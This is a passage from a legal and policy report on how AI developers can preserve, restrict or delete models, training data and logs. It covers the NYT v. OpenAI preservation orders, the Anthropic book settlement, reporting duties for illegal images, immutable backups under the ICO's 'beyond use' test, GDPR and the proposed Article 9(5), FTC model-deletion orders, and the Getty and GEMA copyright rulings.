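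The two sides reached an agreement in October 2025, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved it in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The order ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of September 26, so the company could return to its usual deletion. But OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to save new logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were. The agreement left both sides' duties under Rule 37(e) unchanged.

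Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, rightly advise companies to set data aside rather than destroy it, and to record the costs and privacy problems so that they can negotiate an end to the hold. They also conclude that judges are now inclined to order broad preservation first, which is a lot to infer from one case, especially since Judge Wang had refused the same request in January.

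The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised conversations on January 5, 2026. In March, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, all from before it had installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Once an interim control like this filter is running, new logs no longer show how often the model reproduced protected text without it, and the old logs may be the only record.

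In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it destroyed billions of conversations after the suit began, kept deleting after the May 2025 order, and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations because it had deleted the originals. They also say it made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them. Their most damaging allegation is that OpenAI had already searched its logs for their articles when it told the court it had no means of doing so.

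OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). In an August filing, it said the publishers had mischaracterised events and were attacking practices that are routine in heavily litigated cases (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the publishers' sanctions motion yet. In November, it had still not decided whether the wider case needs a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

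A developer with an output filter should be careful about telling a court that it can't find the relevant conversations, because a filter that can recognise a medical record in an answer before the user sees it can usually recognise the same record in a stored log.

### Pirated books and the Anthropic settlement

A court may want pirated books kept for a while even though, unlike most of the ChatGPT logs, they are unlawful to hold. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement up to that time (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

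The 2025 settlement agreement also requires Anthropic, after final judgment, to destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them. Anthropic must still keep any files it has a legal duty to preserve as evidence, such as for another lawsuit, until that duty ends. Other copyright owners may need the files to prove what the company took. The agreement does not require Anthropic to destroy any model.

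Deleting pirated files early can itself lead to a dispute. According to News Plaintiffs, authors suing OpenAI in the same group of cases as the Times plan a separate motion over OpenAI's destruction of data related to books. A developer that finds a pirated library in its training data should immediately stop training on it, restrict access to it, and ask a court or the other side's lawyers before erasing it.

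### Images that are a crime to possess

This approach fails for child sexual abuse material. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images, with no general exception for a company that wants to keep evidence. A developer may not know that its training data contains these images until a scan confirms a match with a list of known images, but after that it can hardly claim ignorance. The law provides a defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but a dataset gathered from the web could easily contain more.

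Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires an online service provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. After filing the report, the provider must preserve its contents for one year, storing the material securely and letting staff open it only as far as the law requires. It may keep the material longer only to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation. Under a companion section, it must permanently destroy the images if a law enforcement agency asks.

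Congress wrote these rules for companies that carry or store other people's communications. A developer that runs a chatbot may well count as a provider when a user uploads an image. It is much less clear that the protection covers files the developer collected for training. So the developer shouldn't assume that filing a report allows it to preserve those files for a year, and it certainly shouldn't make a "safe copy" for its lawyers.

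Deleting the images quietly is risky too, because destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime. The sensible course is to leave the files where they are, block all access to them, call a lawyer with experience of these cases, report the images, and ask the authorities in writing whether to hand over the files or destroy them. If there is a prosecution, the images stay with the government or the court, and even the defence has to examine them there, so a developer doesn't need a private archive. It can keep other evidence, such as the hashes that matched, the source addresses, the dates and a record of which models were trained on the dataset. Access to the addresses also needs strict limits, since some may still lead to the images.

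### What to keep, and under whose keys

For everything else, under the rules above, the developer needs enough evidence to show what the model contained, what users could get out of it and what the company did about it. The fairly short list below is a starting point for the company's lawyers.

| What to keep | In what form | Who can open it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint that served users while they could reach the content | Encrypted and unaltered, with the software and settings needed to run it | One person from legal and one from security, acting together | Lawyers release the hold |
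| Data lists | Source addresses, hashes, dates and number of copies; the text itself only if a claim depends on it | Legal staff and a named data engineer | Lawyers release the hold and staff have checked the retrained model |
| Test results | Prompts, settings, number of tries, answers and control texts | Legal staff and the testers | Lawyers release the hold |
| Output logs | Conversations that contain the content, plus a random sample, all searchable | A small legal and security team whose access someone audits | Lawyers release the hold, after reviewing its scope every three months |
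| Filter logs | Versions, times switched on and off, number of blocks, and a code for each blocked passage | Security staff, with copies for legal | Lawyers release the hold |

The first step is to seal a copy of the checkpoint before anyone fine-tunes the live model or tries unlearning on it. Staff compute a cryptographic hash of the file and record it with the date. If the hash still matches years later, nobody has changed the weights. Storage cost is rarely a reason to skip this, since a model with a trillion weights takes up only two terabytes at two bytes per weight.

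A developer doesn't usually need to keep every checkpoint from the training run. Earlier ones can help if the parties disagree about when the content entered the model, so lawyers should decide whether to keep them before an automatic clean-up deletes them. Product engineers shouldn't have access to the preserved model, because they have the strongest reasons to reuse it and could put it back into service by accident.

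Deciding which logs to keep takes more judgment. If the developer in Case A normally erases logs after 30 days, its logs contain about 300 leaked copies of the record on the day it finds the problem, and it loses ten of them for each day it waits to suspend deletion. Keeping all 2.1 billion requests from the interim period would preserve every later leak, but it would also expose millions of unrelated people. A random sample of 20 million would contain only about 20 leaks. A better approach is to search the logs for the record and keep the matches, along with a smaller random sample that lets an outsider check what the search missed.

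A filter that saves the full text of every answer it blocks would make about 2,100 new copies of the medical record in 210 days. Saving a keyed hash instead (a code computed from the text with a secret key) lets staff count repeated passages without storing them. A few full examples in the sealed store are enough to show that the filter blocked the right content.

Nobody can set the length of the hold in advance, because lawsuits vary in length. The developer can instead put a review date on each item and require a written reason to keep it. When no reason remains, the developer should destroy the item and record its destruction.

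### Why a hold doesn't justify serving the model

A legal hold doesn't prevent the developer in Case A from withdrawing the model, and the developer shouldn't tell a regulator that it does. One sealed copy of the weights satisfies the hold. Serving the same weights to the public adds ten leaks a day and does nothing to preserve the weights. A live model is also poor evidence, because its developer keeps changing the filters and instructions around it.

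A hold covers information that already exists. It doesn't require a company to keep causing harm in order to record more of it, even though logs from continued service would show what users actually receive. The May 2025 order against OpenAI, for example, stopped the company from deleting logs but did not affect business customers whose conversations it never stored.

Article 18 of the GDPR similarly permits storage and use for legal claims but not ordinary commercial use. A developer that keeps a model in service before it is retrained has to justify that based on the risk to people and the strength of its controls.

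A sealed checkpoint still has to be available for testing. In the OpenAI case, the publishers' experts searched training data on laptops in a controlled room in San Francisco, and a similar room would let both sides test a model without releasing it. The publishers say that their searches were repeatedly interrupted and that OpenAI engineers erased search results from one machine, so the legal hold should also cover the experts' workspace.

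### Applying the procedure to the three cases

In Case A, the developer seals the checkpoint, keeps the matching logs with restricted access, and tells the patient what it has kept and why. It shouldn't delete its copy of the source record before asking whether the patient plans to bring a claim.

In Case B there may be no claimant, but a government investigation is foreseeable, so the developer keeps the checkpoint and the specialists' test results. Because both are dangerous if stolen, the developer should keep as few copies as possible, in its most secure storage. It should show outsiders the scores before it considers showing them the answers.

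In Case C, the developer blocks access to the image files, reports them and follows the authorities' written instructions on handing them over or destroying them. It keeps the hashes and dates. It also gets legal advice before storing the checkpoint, even in sealed form, because the legal status of the weights is still unsettled.

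## What the handling of immutable backups allows and requires

Organisations that keep backups often hold data that they should delete but can't yet. For example, when a customer asks a company to erase a record, staff may delete it from the live database while a copy remains in a backup that nobody can change for weeks. Privacy regulators have said what they expect during that wait, and a developer waiting to retrain a model might try to rely on the same rules. The rules suit a sealed checkpoint well but a model still in use much less well, because regulators may excuse an organisation for keeping data it can't delete, but only if it stops using the data.

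### How write-once storage works

An immutable backup is a stored copy that nobody can change or delete before a set date. Engineers call the technique write once, read many (WORM). The storage service records an expiry date when a file arrives and rejects every command to overwrite or permanently delete the file before that date.

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the manual for a lock in Amazon's cloud storage, describes two modes. In governance mode, most users can't delete a locked file, but staff with a special permission can. In compliance mode, not even the account's owner can shorten the lock period or delete the file before it ends, though staff can extend it. The only way to destroy the file sooner is to delete the whole account. Amazon also offers a legal-hold lock, which lasts until somebody with permission removes it. A file with both locks stays protected until both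 have ended.

A locked file can appear deleted while it is still stored. If staff delete it without naming a particular version, the service reports success but only adds a marker that hides the locked version. When the lock expires, the file can be deleted but isn't deleted automatically, so the company also needs a rule that deletes it.

Ransomware is one reason to accept these restrictions. Criminals encrypt a company's files and demand money to unlock them. A company with good backups can refuse to pay, so attackers try to destroy the backups too. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests blocking every request to alter or delete a backup. A lock that administrators can lift gives less protection, because an attacker may have stolen an administrator's password.

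Record-keeping law is another reason. US brokers that stored their records electronically used to have to use WORM storage. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) also allows a system that logs every change, with its time and author, and can re-create the original. Neither option lets a broker permanently erase a record before its retention period ends.

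### Why nobody can cut out one person's record

The lock covers a whole file, and a nightly backup often packs an entire database into a few large files, so one customer's details are locked together with everyone else's. Staff could write a new copy without them, but the original would stay locked until the lock expires. An exception for privacy requests wouldn't help much, since an attacker could use it to destroy the backup.

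A company can get round this by encrypting each person's records with a separate key and keeping the keys outside the backup. When somebody asks for erasure, staff destroy that person's key, which makes the records unreadable. The company has to set this up before it takes the backup. The method doesn't work for a trained model, because the model has no separate record to encrypt.

### The four "beyond use" conditions

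In August 2012 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, accepted that organisations can't always delete data when they should. It asked them to put such data "beyond use" instead. Gold (2012), a legal commentary on the guidance, lists four conditions:

- **No use.** The organisation can't use the data, or won't try to, for a decision about any person or in a way that affects the person concerned.
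- **No access.** It doesn't let any other organisation have the data.
- **Security.** It protects the data with suitable technical and organisational measures.
- **Deletion.** It commits to deleting the data permanently if or when that becomes possible.

In return, the ICO said it wouldn't act against an organisation for keeping the data too long, or require the organisation to give people copies. Technology Law Dispatch notes that a court could still order the organisation to hand the data over.

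The 2012 guidance interpreted a data protection act that Parliament has since replaced, so a developer shouldn't count on the same leniency now. But the ICO still uses the test. In its guidance on erasure, the ICO says organisations have to deal with backups as well as live systems, and that the key issue is putting the backup data beyond use. An organisation may keep a backup only until it is replaced on an established schedule, and may not use the data for anything else. The ICO thinks keeping data this way may be unlikely to pose a significant risk, depending on the context.

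Moving data offline isn't enough to meet the test. In its guidance on how long to keep data, the ICO points out that an organisation storing data offline is still processing it, must justify holding it, and must be ready to answer requests for copies. For police and other law enforcement bodies, the ICO's *The right to erasure and the right to restriction* treats putting data beyond use as the minimum when deletion isn't technically possible.

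The ICO also wants organisations to be "absolutely clear" with people about what will happen to their data, including in backups. In 2012 it was partly concerned that some organisations had told people their data was deleted when it was only archived and could be restored. "We have deleted your data" is false while a backup still holds it. A clear reply would be: "We erased your record from our live systems on March 3. One backup still contains it. We won't use that copy, and we will delete the backup on April 7."

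### What European regulators found in 2025

Many organisations have no such plan for their backups, according to the *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. During 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups.

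Many organisations had no procedure for applying an erasure request to a backup and waited until the backup expired or a newer one overwrote it. Many also excluded backup data from erasure requests by default, without giving a reason. Retention periods varied widely. One authority found it hard to tell whether organisations that deleted data in stages over long periods were acting "without undue delay", as the law requires. The EDPB hasn't settled what that phrase means for backups and says it may issue guidance.

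The study's figure counts authorities, so it doesn't show that half of all organisations handle backups badly. The sample was also far from random. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and fewer than one in ten replied. Most of those they questioned had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Practice may well be worse among the organisations that didn't reply, because the EDPB lists the lack of a procedure and the fear of an investigation among the possible reasons for not answering.

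The EDPB accepts that altering a backup isn't always advisable, because backups are meant to preserve data intact. It advises organisations that leave backups alone to keep track of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, to any system they restore. Some organisations instead overwrote the requester's data with random characters, which works only if staff can still edit the backup.

### California's rule for archived data

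California allows a longer wait. The state privacy agency's regulations, in force since January 1, 2026, require a business to erase a person's data from its existing systems but let it leave archives and backups until it restores the backup to an active system, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose (CPPA, 2026). JD Supra reports that the state's attorney general rejected a full exemption for backups because the duty to delete is only delayed.

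In Britain an organisation is expected to replace the backup on a schedule, whereas a Californian business that never touches an old archive could keep the record in it indefinitely. If the business uses the archive commercially even once, it must then delete the record, however inconvenient that might be.

### A worked example

Suppose a company that books medical appointments backs up its database every morning and locks each backup for 35 days. On the afternoon of day 0, staff erase a patient's record from the live database at the patient's request. That morning's backup still contains the record and expires on day 35. The company has one month to answer the request, so it has to reply while the backup copy still exists, and the reply should give the date that copy expires.

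On day 20, ransomware destroys the live database. The latest backup contains no erased records, but investigators find that the attackers got in on the evening of day 0, so the newest backup the company trusts is from that morning. Restoring it brings back the patient's erased record.

To undo this, the company needs an erasure log that lists each deletion and its date. Staff use it to repeat every deletion made after the backup.

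| Day | What staff do | Where the record remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Erase the record from the live database and enter the deletion in the log | Backup from that morning |
| 20, before reconnecting | Restore the backup on machines cut off from users | Backup and restored database |
| 20, after checking the log | Repeat all deletions made since the backup, then reconnect | Backup |
| 35 | Confirm that the automatic rule has deleted the expired backup | Nowhere |

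On day 20, staff need to repeat the deletions before the restored system makes a new backup. Otherwise, the patient's record goes into a file locked for another 35 days, until day 55, and the company breaks its promise to the patient.

The company should keep the log outside the database. Otherwise, restoring the morning backup would also restore a version of the log from before the patient's request. The company has to keep each entry at least as long as any backup that might contain the record. The entry should hold only what staff need to find the record, such as a customer number, because including the diagnosis would create another copy of it. The CPPA's regulations expressly let a business keep a record of a deletion request so it can make sure the data stays deleted.

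### Testing a checkpoint in locked storage

A sealed checkpoint can meet all four conditions. Under a legal hold, the developer in Case A is keeping a copy of the model that leaked the medical record. The condition on use bars anyone from running this copy for ordinary business. It also bars fine-tuning the copy into a new product or using it to write training examples for its replacement, because either could pass the record to another model. The developer may still run it for a court-ordered test, since the ICO's 2012 guidance allowed for court orders.

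The developer can meet the access condition by encrypting the file and holding the keys itself, even if another company runs the storage. The developer also has to deal with any copies that a hosting partner or customer already has, because encrypting its own backup does little for the patient if a partner is still serving the same weights.

The condition on deletion affects which lock to choose. If the developer locks the checkpoint in compliance mode for seven years and the dispute ends after one, it must keep the medical record six years longer than necessary. A safer choice is a 100-day lock that lawyers extend at each three-monthly review, along with the separate legal-hold lock in case somebody forgets to extend it. When the lawyers release the hold, the developer waits at most 100 days before it can delete the file. Only a few people should have permission to remove the legal-hold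 lock, since anyone with that permission can remove it at any time.

The developer in Case C shouldn't put the suspected child abuse images into locked storage. If the authorities told it to destroy them, it could obey only by deleting its storage account. An automatic nightly backup of the training set could copy the images there by accident, so engineers should stop the backup as soon as they block access to the files. The beyond-use test comes from data protection law and doesn't make it legal to possess such images.

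The four conditions are still a sensible checklist for storing a dangerous checkpoint in Case B, even though there may be no person whose data needs protection. Security matters most in this case, and the commitment to delete achieves less because retraining may not remove the knowledge.

### Testing a model in service

A model in service clearly fails the condition on use, because every answer uses the weights. The developer also cannot claim the delay that California allows for backups, because the model is an active system in commercial use.

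One passage in the ICO's 2012 guidance helps the developer. As Gold describes it, the ICO accepted that an organisation might have to leave data on a live system because deleting it would also delete other people's data from the same batch. A model's weights are an extreme case of such a batch. But the ICO was dealing with an organisation that kept the data without using it as it would use live data. Being unable to separate a record from the rest therefore justifies keeping both for a time, but not running the model.

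The developer's best reply is that the condition concerns use of the personal data, not use of the file that contains it. The ICO's wording, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers use "in a manner that affects the individual in any way". When someone asks the model to correct a spreadsheet formula, the model uses weights that also hold the medical record, but the patient is no worse off. If a filter reliably blocked the record whenever the model was about to reveal it, the developer could argue that it had taken the content out of use while leaving the model running.

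Developers made a similar argument to the ICO in 2024, when it consulted on people's rights over generative AI. They said that retraining a model to erase personal data was impractical and argued for using filters instead. In *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the ICO replied that filters may not be enough because they "do not actually remove the data from the model". It said developers must be able to act on people's requests about the training data and, if the trained model contains personal data, about the model itself.

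That answer doesn't settle the argument. A locked backup also still contains the data, and the ICO tolerates it. In its response on generative AI, the ICO doesn't discuss whether a filtered model could count as beyond use, and "may not be enough" is weaker than "never enough". But the ICO did warn that processing may be unlawful if a developer has no effective way to comply with requests.

### What would have to be true for the reply to hold

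The filter would have to recognise the record in every form that could reveal it, including a paraphrase, a translation or a "yes" to "Does this man have diabetes?" Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* calls filters inherently unreliable because they can't cover every use case. This is a strong objection to a filter meant to protect everybody whose data was in the training set, but a weaker one in Case A, where the developer knows the text and the person's name and can test the filter against both.

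Even a filter that caught every mention of the record might not stop the model from using part of it. Suppose a recruiter asks the model to rank five job applicants, one of whom is the patient. The model might rank the patient lower because of the diagnosis without mentioning any illness, so the filter would have nothing to block. This would breach the ICO's condition, which forbids using personal data to inform a decision about someone. The developer can test whether a memorised record has this effect by giving the model the same application under the patient's name and under many invented names. If the patient does consistently worse, the developer would have to stop the model from assessing this person at all.

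The same protection would have to cover every way of reaching the model, including older versions, business accounts with their own settings and partners' servers. Nobody outside could hold the weights, because anyone running the model on their own computer can leave out the filter. An open-weight model therefore can't meet the conditions, even if the developer's website filters it perfectly.

The filter's error rate would also have to be close to zero, since a sealed backup leaks nothing in normal operation. Case A would be expected to produce about 2,100 leaks before retraining. A filter that stopped 99% of them would let through about 21, and one that stopped 99.9% would let through about two. Even the better filter would expose the patient's record to strangers. Separate evidence is needed to judge how close real filters come to these rates.

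Finally, the developer would need a firm date for deletion. The ICO's condition is deletion when it becomes possible. The booking company can't shorten its 35-day lock once it is set, but the developer's 210 days depend largely on its own priorities.

The reply is therefore most convincing for a known text about a named person in a hosted model, with a tested filter and a fixed retraining date. Even then, the developer would do better to describe the filter as a way to reduce harm than to tell the patient that the data is beyond use. Measurements can support the claim that the filter reduces harm, but calling the data beyond use depends on a reading of the test that the ICO hasn't endorsed.

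### An erasure log for models

Developers should adopt the erasure log whatever they think of that argument, because they also restore old versions. If a new model proves faulty, engineers may restore the previous checkpoint within minutes, which brings back any content that retraining had removed.

A database operator can use a log to repeat deletions after restoring a backup, but a model developer has no quick way to delete content from a checkpoint. The developer's log should therefore list every checkpoint that contains the content and the controls each one needs. The deployment system should check this log automatically and load an affected checkpoint only if its controls are running, because an engineer dealing with a failure is unlikely to remember a complaint from last year.

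The log also has to cover the training data. If the developer deletes the medical record from its stored dataset and later collects the same web page again, the next model may learn the record again. Under the CPPA's regulations, a business that corrects a person's data similarly has to consider whether the next delivery from a data broker, a company that sells personal information, will overwrite the correction. A model developer can take the equivalent precaution by checking each new batch of training data against the log before training starts.

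## Deciding whether the model may stay in service

Unlike a sealed checkpoint, a model in service keeps producing answers while it waits for retraining. Within days of finding the content, the developer has to decide whether to keep running the model, restrict it or take it down. The legal test depends on the content. Privacy regulators ask what is proportionate. Courts disagree about whether a model's weights can be an unlawful copy of a copyrighted work. With illegal images, the cost of compliance is no excuse. No general law forbids a model from containing dangerous but lawful knowledge, so the main tests for it come from developers' own safety policies and an EU code of practice.

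### Personal data and the French timing rule

Under the GDPR, a developer has one month to answer a request to erase or correct someone's data. It can take three months if the request is complex, but it must tell the person about the extension. If the developer can't retrain the model in that time, CNIL lets it consider filters. CNIL sets no limit on the wait until the next training run.

Suppose the patient in Case A complains on the day the developer finds the problem. The developer has to reply by about day 30, or day 90 with the extension, and the retrained model won't be ready until day 210. A filter could cover the four months after day 90, but only if the developer can justify not retraining sooner and can show that the filter works and that users can't get round it.

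Whether the developer can justify the wait depends on a balance. On one side, CNIL puts the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure would do to the person. On the other, it puts the developer's freedom to run a business, which depends on how feasible the remedy is and what it costs in computing, money, staff and environmental impact. Its guidance gives two examples:

- A language model trained on many public sources correctly tells users what certain public figures do. One of them asks to be erased, and retraining would be very expensive. The developer can in principle refuse.
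- A model built to help insurers has learned from real claims. A claimant finds that it reveals the financial settlement of their case in answer to some questions. The developer must in principle propose a way to deal with the request.

Case A is much closer to the insurance example. The patient is a private person, the data concerns their health, and strangers are already receiving it. But even there, CNIL doesn't say that the developer must retrain immediately, so a filter could be acceptable for a while.

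Retraining costs more for larger models, so this test gives the largest developers the best excuse for delay. CNIL partly deals with this by treating a refusal as provisional. A developer that can refuse a request today may have to grant it later if unlearning improves. The guidance is also only one regulator's reading of the GDPR. It doesn't bind the courts, and a regulator in another country could be stricter.

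### Sensitive data and the proposed Article 9(5)

Health records raise a further problem because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data about health, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but it doesn't apply if someone else put a patient's record online. A developer that collects text from the web will almost certainly pick up some sensitive data that no exception clearly covers.

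In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under a new Article 9(5), the developer would first have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data, then remove any it found anyway. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The explanatory text, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU digital simplification to soften data, AI rules*, gives an example that fits Case A well, that of memorised data whose removal would require "re-engineering" the model.

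The EDPB and the EDPS (the regulator that supervises the EU's own institutions) supported the aim in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026) but asked for tighter limits. They wanted the article itself to cover only "incidental and residual" data, meaning leftovers that the developer neither sought nor needs, and to exclude what users type into prompts. They also wanted developers to document their attempts to delete the data, taking account of current technology and the effect on the people concerned, and to protect any remaining data from reuse for other purposes.

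The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council, accepted most of this in a May draft (Council of the EU, 2026). The draft limited the exception to incidental and residual data and allowed developers to keep such data only if erasing it was impossible or took "manifestly disproportionate effort". Developers would have to test their protective measures regularly and document the results. The draft left out the regulators' request that a developer consider the effect on people when judging whether deletion takes too much effort.

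The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. According to Cornelißen's summary in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), sensitive data must be deleted or, where that is technically impossible, kept out of outputs and away from third parties. The table compares the four stages, using this summary for the last one.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Regulators, February 2026 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
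|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Sensitive data in developing and operating AI | Incidental and residual data only, excluding prompts | Incidental and residual data only, excluding prompts | Incidental and residual data, never collected on purpose |
| When the developer may keep it | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Deletion is impossible or disproportionate, shown by documented effort | Erasure is impossible or takes manifestly disproportionate effort | Deletion is technically impossible |
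| What the developer must then do | Keep it out of outputs and from third parties | Also prevent reuse for other purposes, throughout the model's life | Also prevent further processing, with regular tests and records | Keep it out of outputs and from third parties |

Retraining in Case A is possible but slow and expensive. If the final law excuses a developer only when deletion is technically impossible, the developer couldn't rely on the cost of retraining. If it also excuses disproportionate effort, the developer would have a reasonable argument for waiting until day 210. That argument wouldn't cover the source record in its stored training data, which is easy to delete once any legal hold ends.

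The words "further processing" in the May draft could also cause trouble, because taken literally they would stop the developer from running the model, since every answer uses weights that hold the record. The drafters can't have meant this, because the same exception expressly covers the operation of AI systems. They probably meant that a developer mustn't make use of the sensitive data itself, which is similar to the reading of the UK's "beyond use" test that would let a filtered model keep running.

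No developer can rely on Article 9(5) yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can it start negotiating the final text with the Council. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that opposing camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October. Until the law changes, the existing Article 9 applies, and the developer in Case A may be breaking it however good its filter is.

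### The argument over the reform

Privacy groups have mostly attacked a different part of the package. Any use of personal data needs a legal basis, such as the company's "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent unless the interests of the people affected outweigh the company's. The Council's new Article 88bis would state that developers can use this basis to build and run AI.

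noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, calls the change "digital expropriation". In noyb's view, the text makes AI processing lawful more or less automatically, including the use of decades-old data and data about people who have never been an AI company's customers. The Council did add references to the right to object and to the duty to take protective measures, but noyb points out that the GDPR already contains both.

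EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, has been less uniformly critical. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomes the Council's decision to drop several of the Commission's changes, including a narrower definition of personal data. But EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that "dangerous risks remain".

Supporters reply that developers already rely on legitimate interest and that the reform makes the law clearer. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, counts this as a real gain because legal uncertainty has held back European AI development. Cornelißen notes that the developer would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. The EDPB and EDPS agree that legitimate interest can sometimes justify AI development, but they think current law already allows this, so a new article is unnecessary. If Parliament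 keeps the article, they want it to state explicitly that the developer must identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary and carry out the balancing test each time.

If the balancing test survives, noyb overstates the case by calling the processing automatically lawful. Its criticism is stronger for someone in the patient's position. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* observes that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a developer has trained the model. A patient who objects on the day of the leak may wait 210 days for retraining to remove the record from the weights. Until then, the right to object protects the patient about as well as the filter does.

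noyb's statement doesn't deal with Article 9(5), but critics could make a similar argument against it. A developer would decide for itself whether removal took too much effort, and it would have the strongest excuse if it had built a model from which nothing could be removed. Latvia raised another objection in comments to the Council of the EU, arguing that a special exception for AI undermines the principle that privacy law should treat all technologies alike.

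The best argument for the exception is that without it, a developer could break the law by collecting a single web page about someone's illness, however carefully it had filtered the rest. Even the regulators accept that developers can't always avoid such data. The May draft's duty to test and document the protection would also give a regulator something to check. Dropping that duty would be a mistake, because the public would then have to take the developer's word that removal was too hard and that the filter worked.

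### When a regulator can order deletion

In several settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete, not just filter, models built from data they had obtained or used unlawfully.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition included a similar requirement.

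These orders are meant to stop a company from profiting from a model it could only build by breaking the law. An output filter doesn't prevent that, because the company still benefits from the data even if nobody sees it again.

None of these companies ran a large general-purpose model, and all of them settled, so the cases don't show how a court would treat an order to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because its training data included one unlawful record among trillions of tokens. A court might well find such an order excessive. The developer would be in a much weaker position if it had promised customers not to train on their files and then trained on them anyway. In Case A, the developer therefore needs to know whether the medical record came from a public web page or a customer's upload. If an agency orders deletion during a legal hold, the developer should ask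 the agency and the court to resolve the conflict before it destroys the sealed checkpoint.

### Copyright and the question of a copy

For copyrighted text, a filter can stop the model from giving users new copies. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether the weights themselves count as a copy, a question two courts answered in opposite ways within a week in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability had trained on pictures including some from Getty's library. Getty gave up its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.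 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an infringing copy could be intangible, but that the model wasn't one, because it didn't store or reproduce Getty's works. Getty won only a narrow claim about its trade marks.

*GEMA v. OpenAI* concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed the Munich Regional Court that ChatGPT could reproduce them in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though nobody could identify where in the weights they were stored. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this exception didn't cover lasting memorisation. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

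The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court had evidence that the model before it reproduced particular texts almost word for word, while the evidence before the London judge was that a different model stored none of the works. An English court might rule differently on a model that had memorised nearly all of a novel, but it would still have to interpret the English statute, and German precedent wouldn't bind it.

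Both rulings come from courts of first instance. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of the infringing copy. A developer should check the status of any appeal before relying on either ruling.

For now, whether the model may stay in service depends partly on the country. If the developer runs the model on servers in Germany and has confirmed that it memorised protected lyrics, even a perfect output filter would address only half of the Munich ruling, because the copy in the weights would remain. The developer would need a licence, a legal exception or a different model without the lyrics. In England, blocking the output is a stronger defence, and Getty's decision to drop its output claim suggests that prompt action can remove the main reason to sue. In either country the developer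 can try to buy a licence to cover the time until retraining, but that isn't an option for a medical record or an illegal image.

### What the law says about models and illegal images

Criminal law gives a developer much less discretion. UK law prohibits making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs or "pseudo-photographs" of children. A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made. US federal law covers real images of abuse, computer-generated images practically indistinguishable from them, and images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate US offence covers obscene drawings and other artificial depictions.

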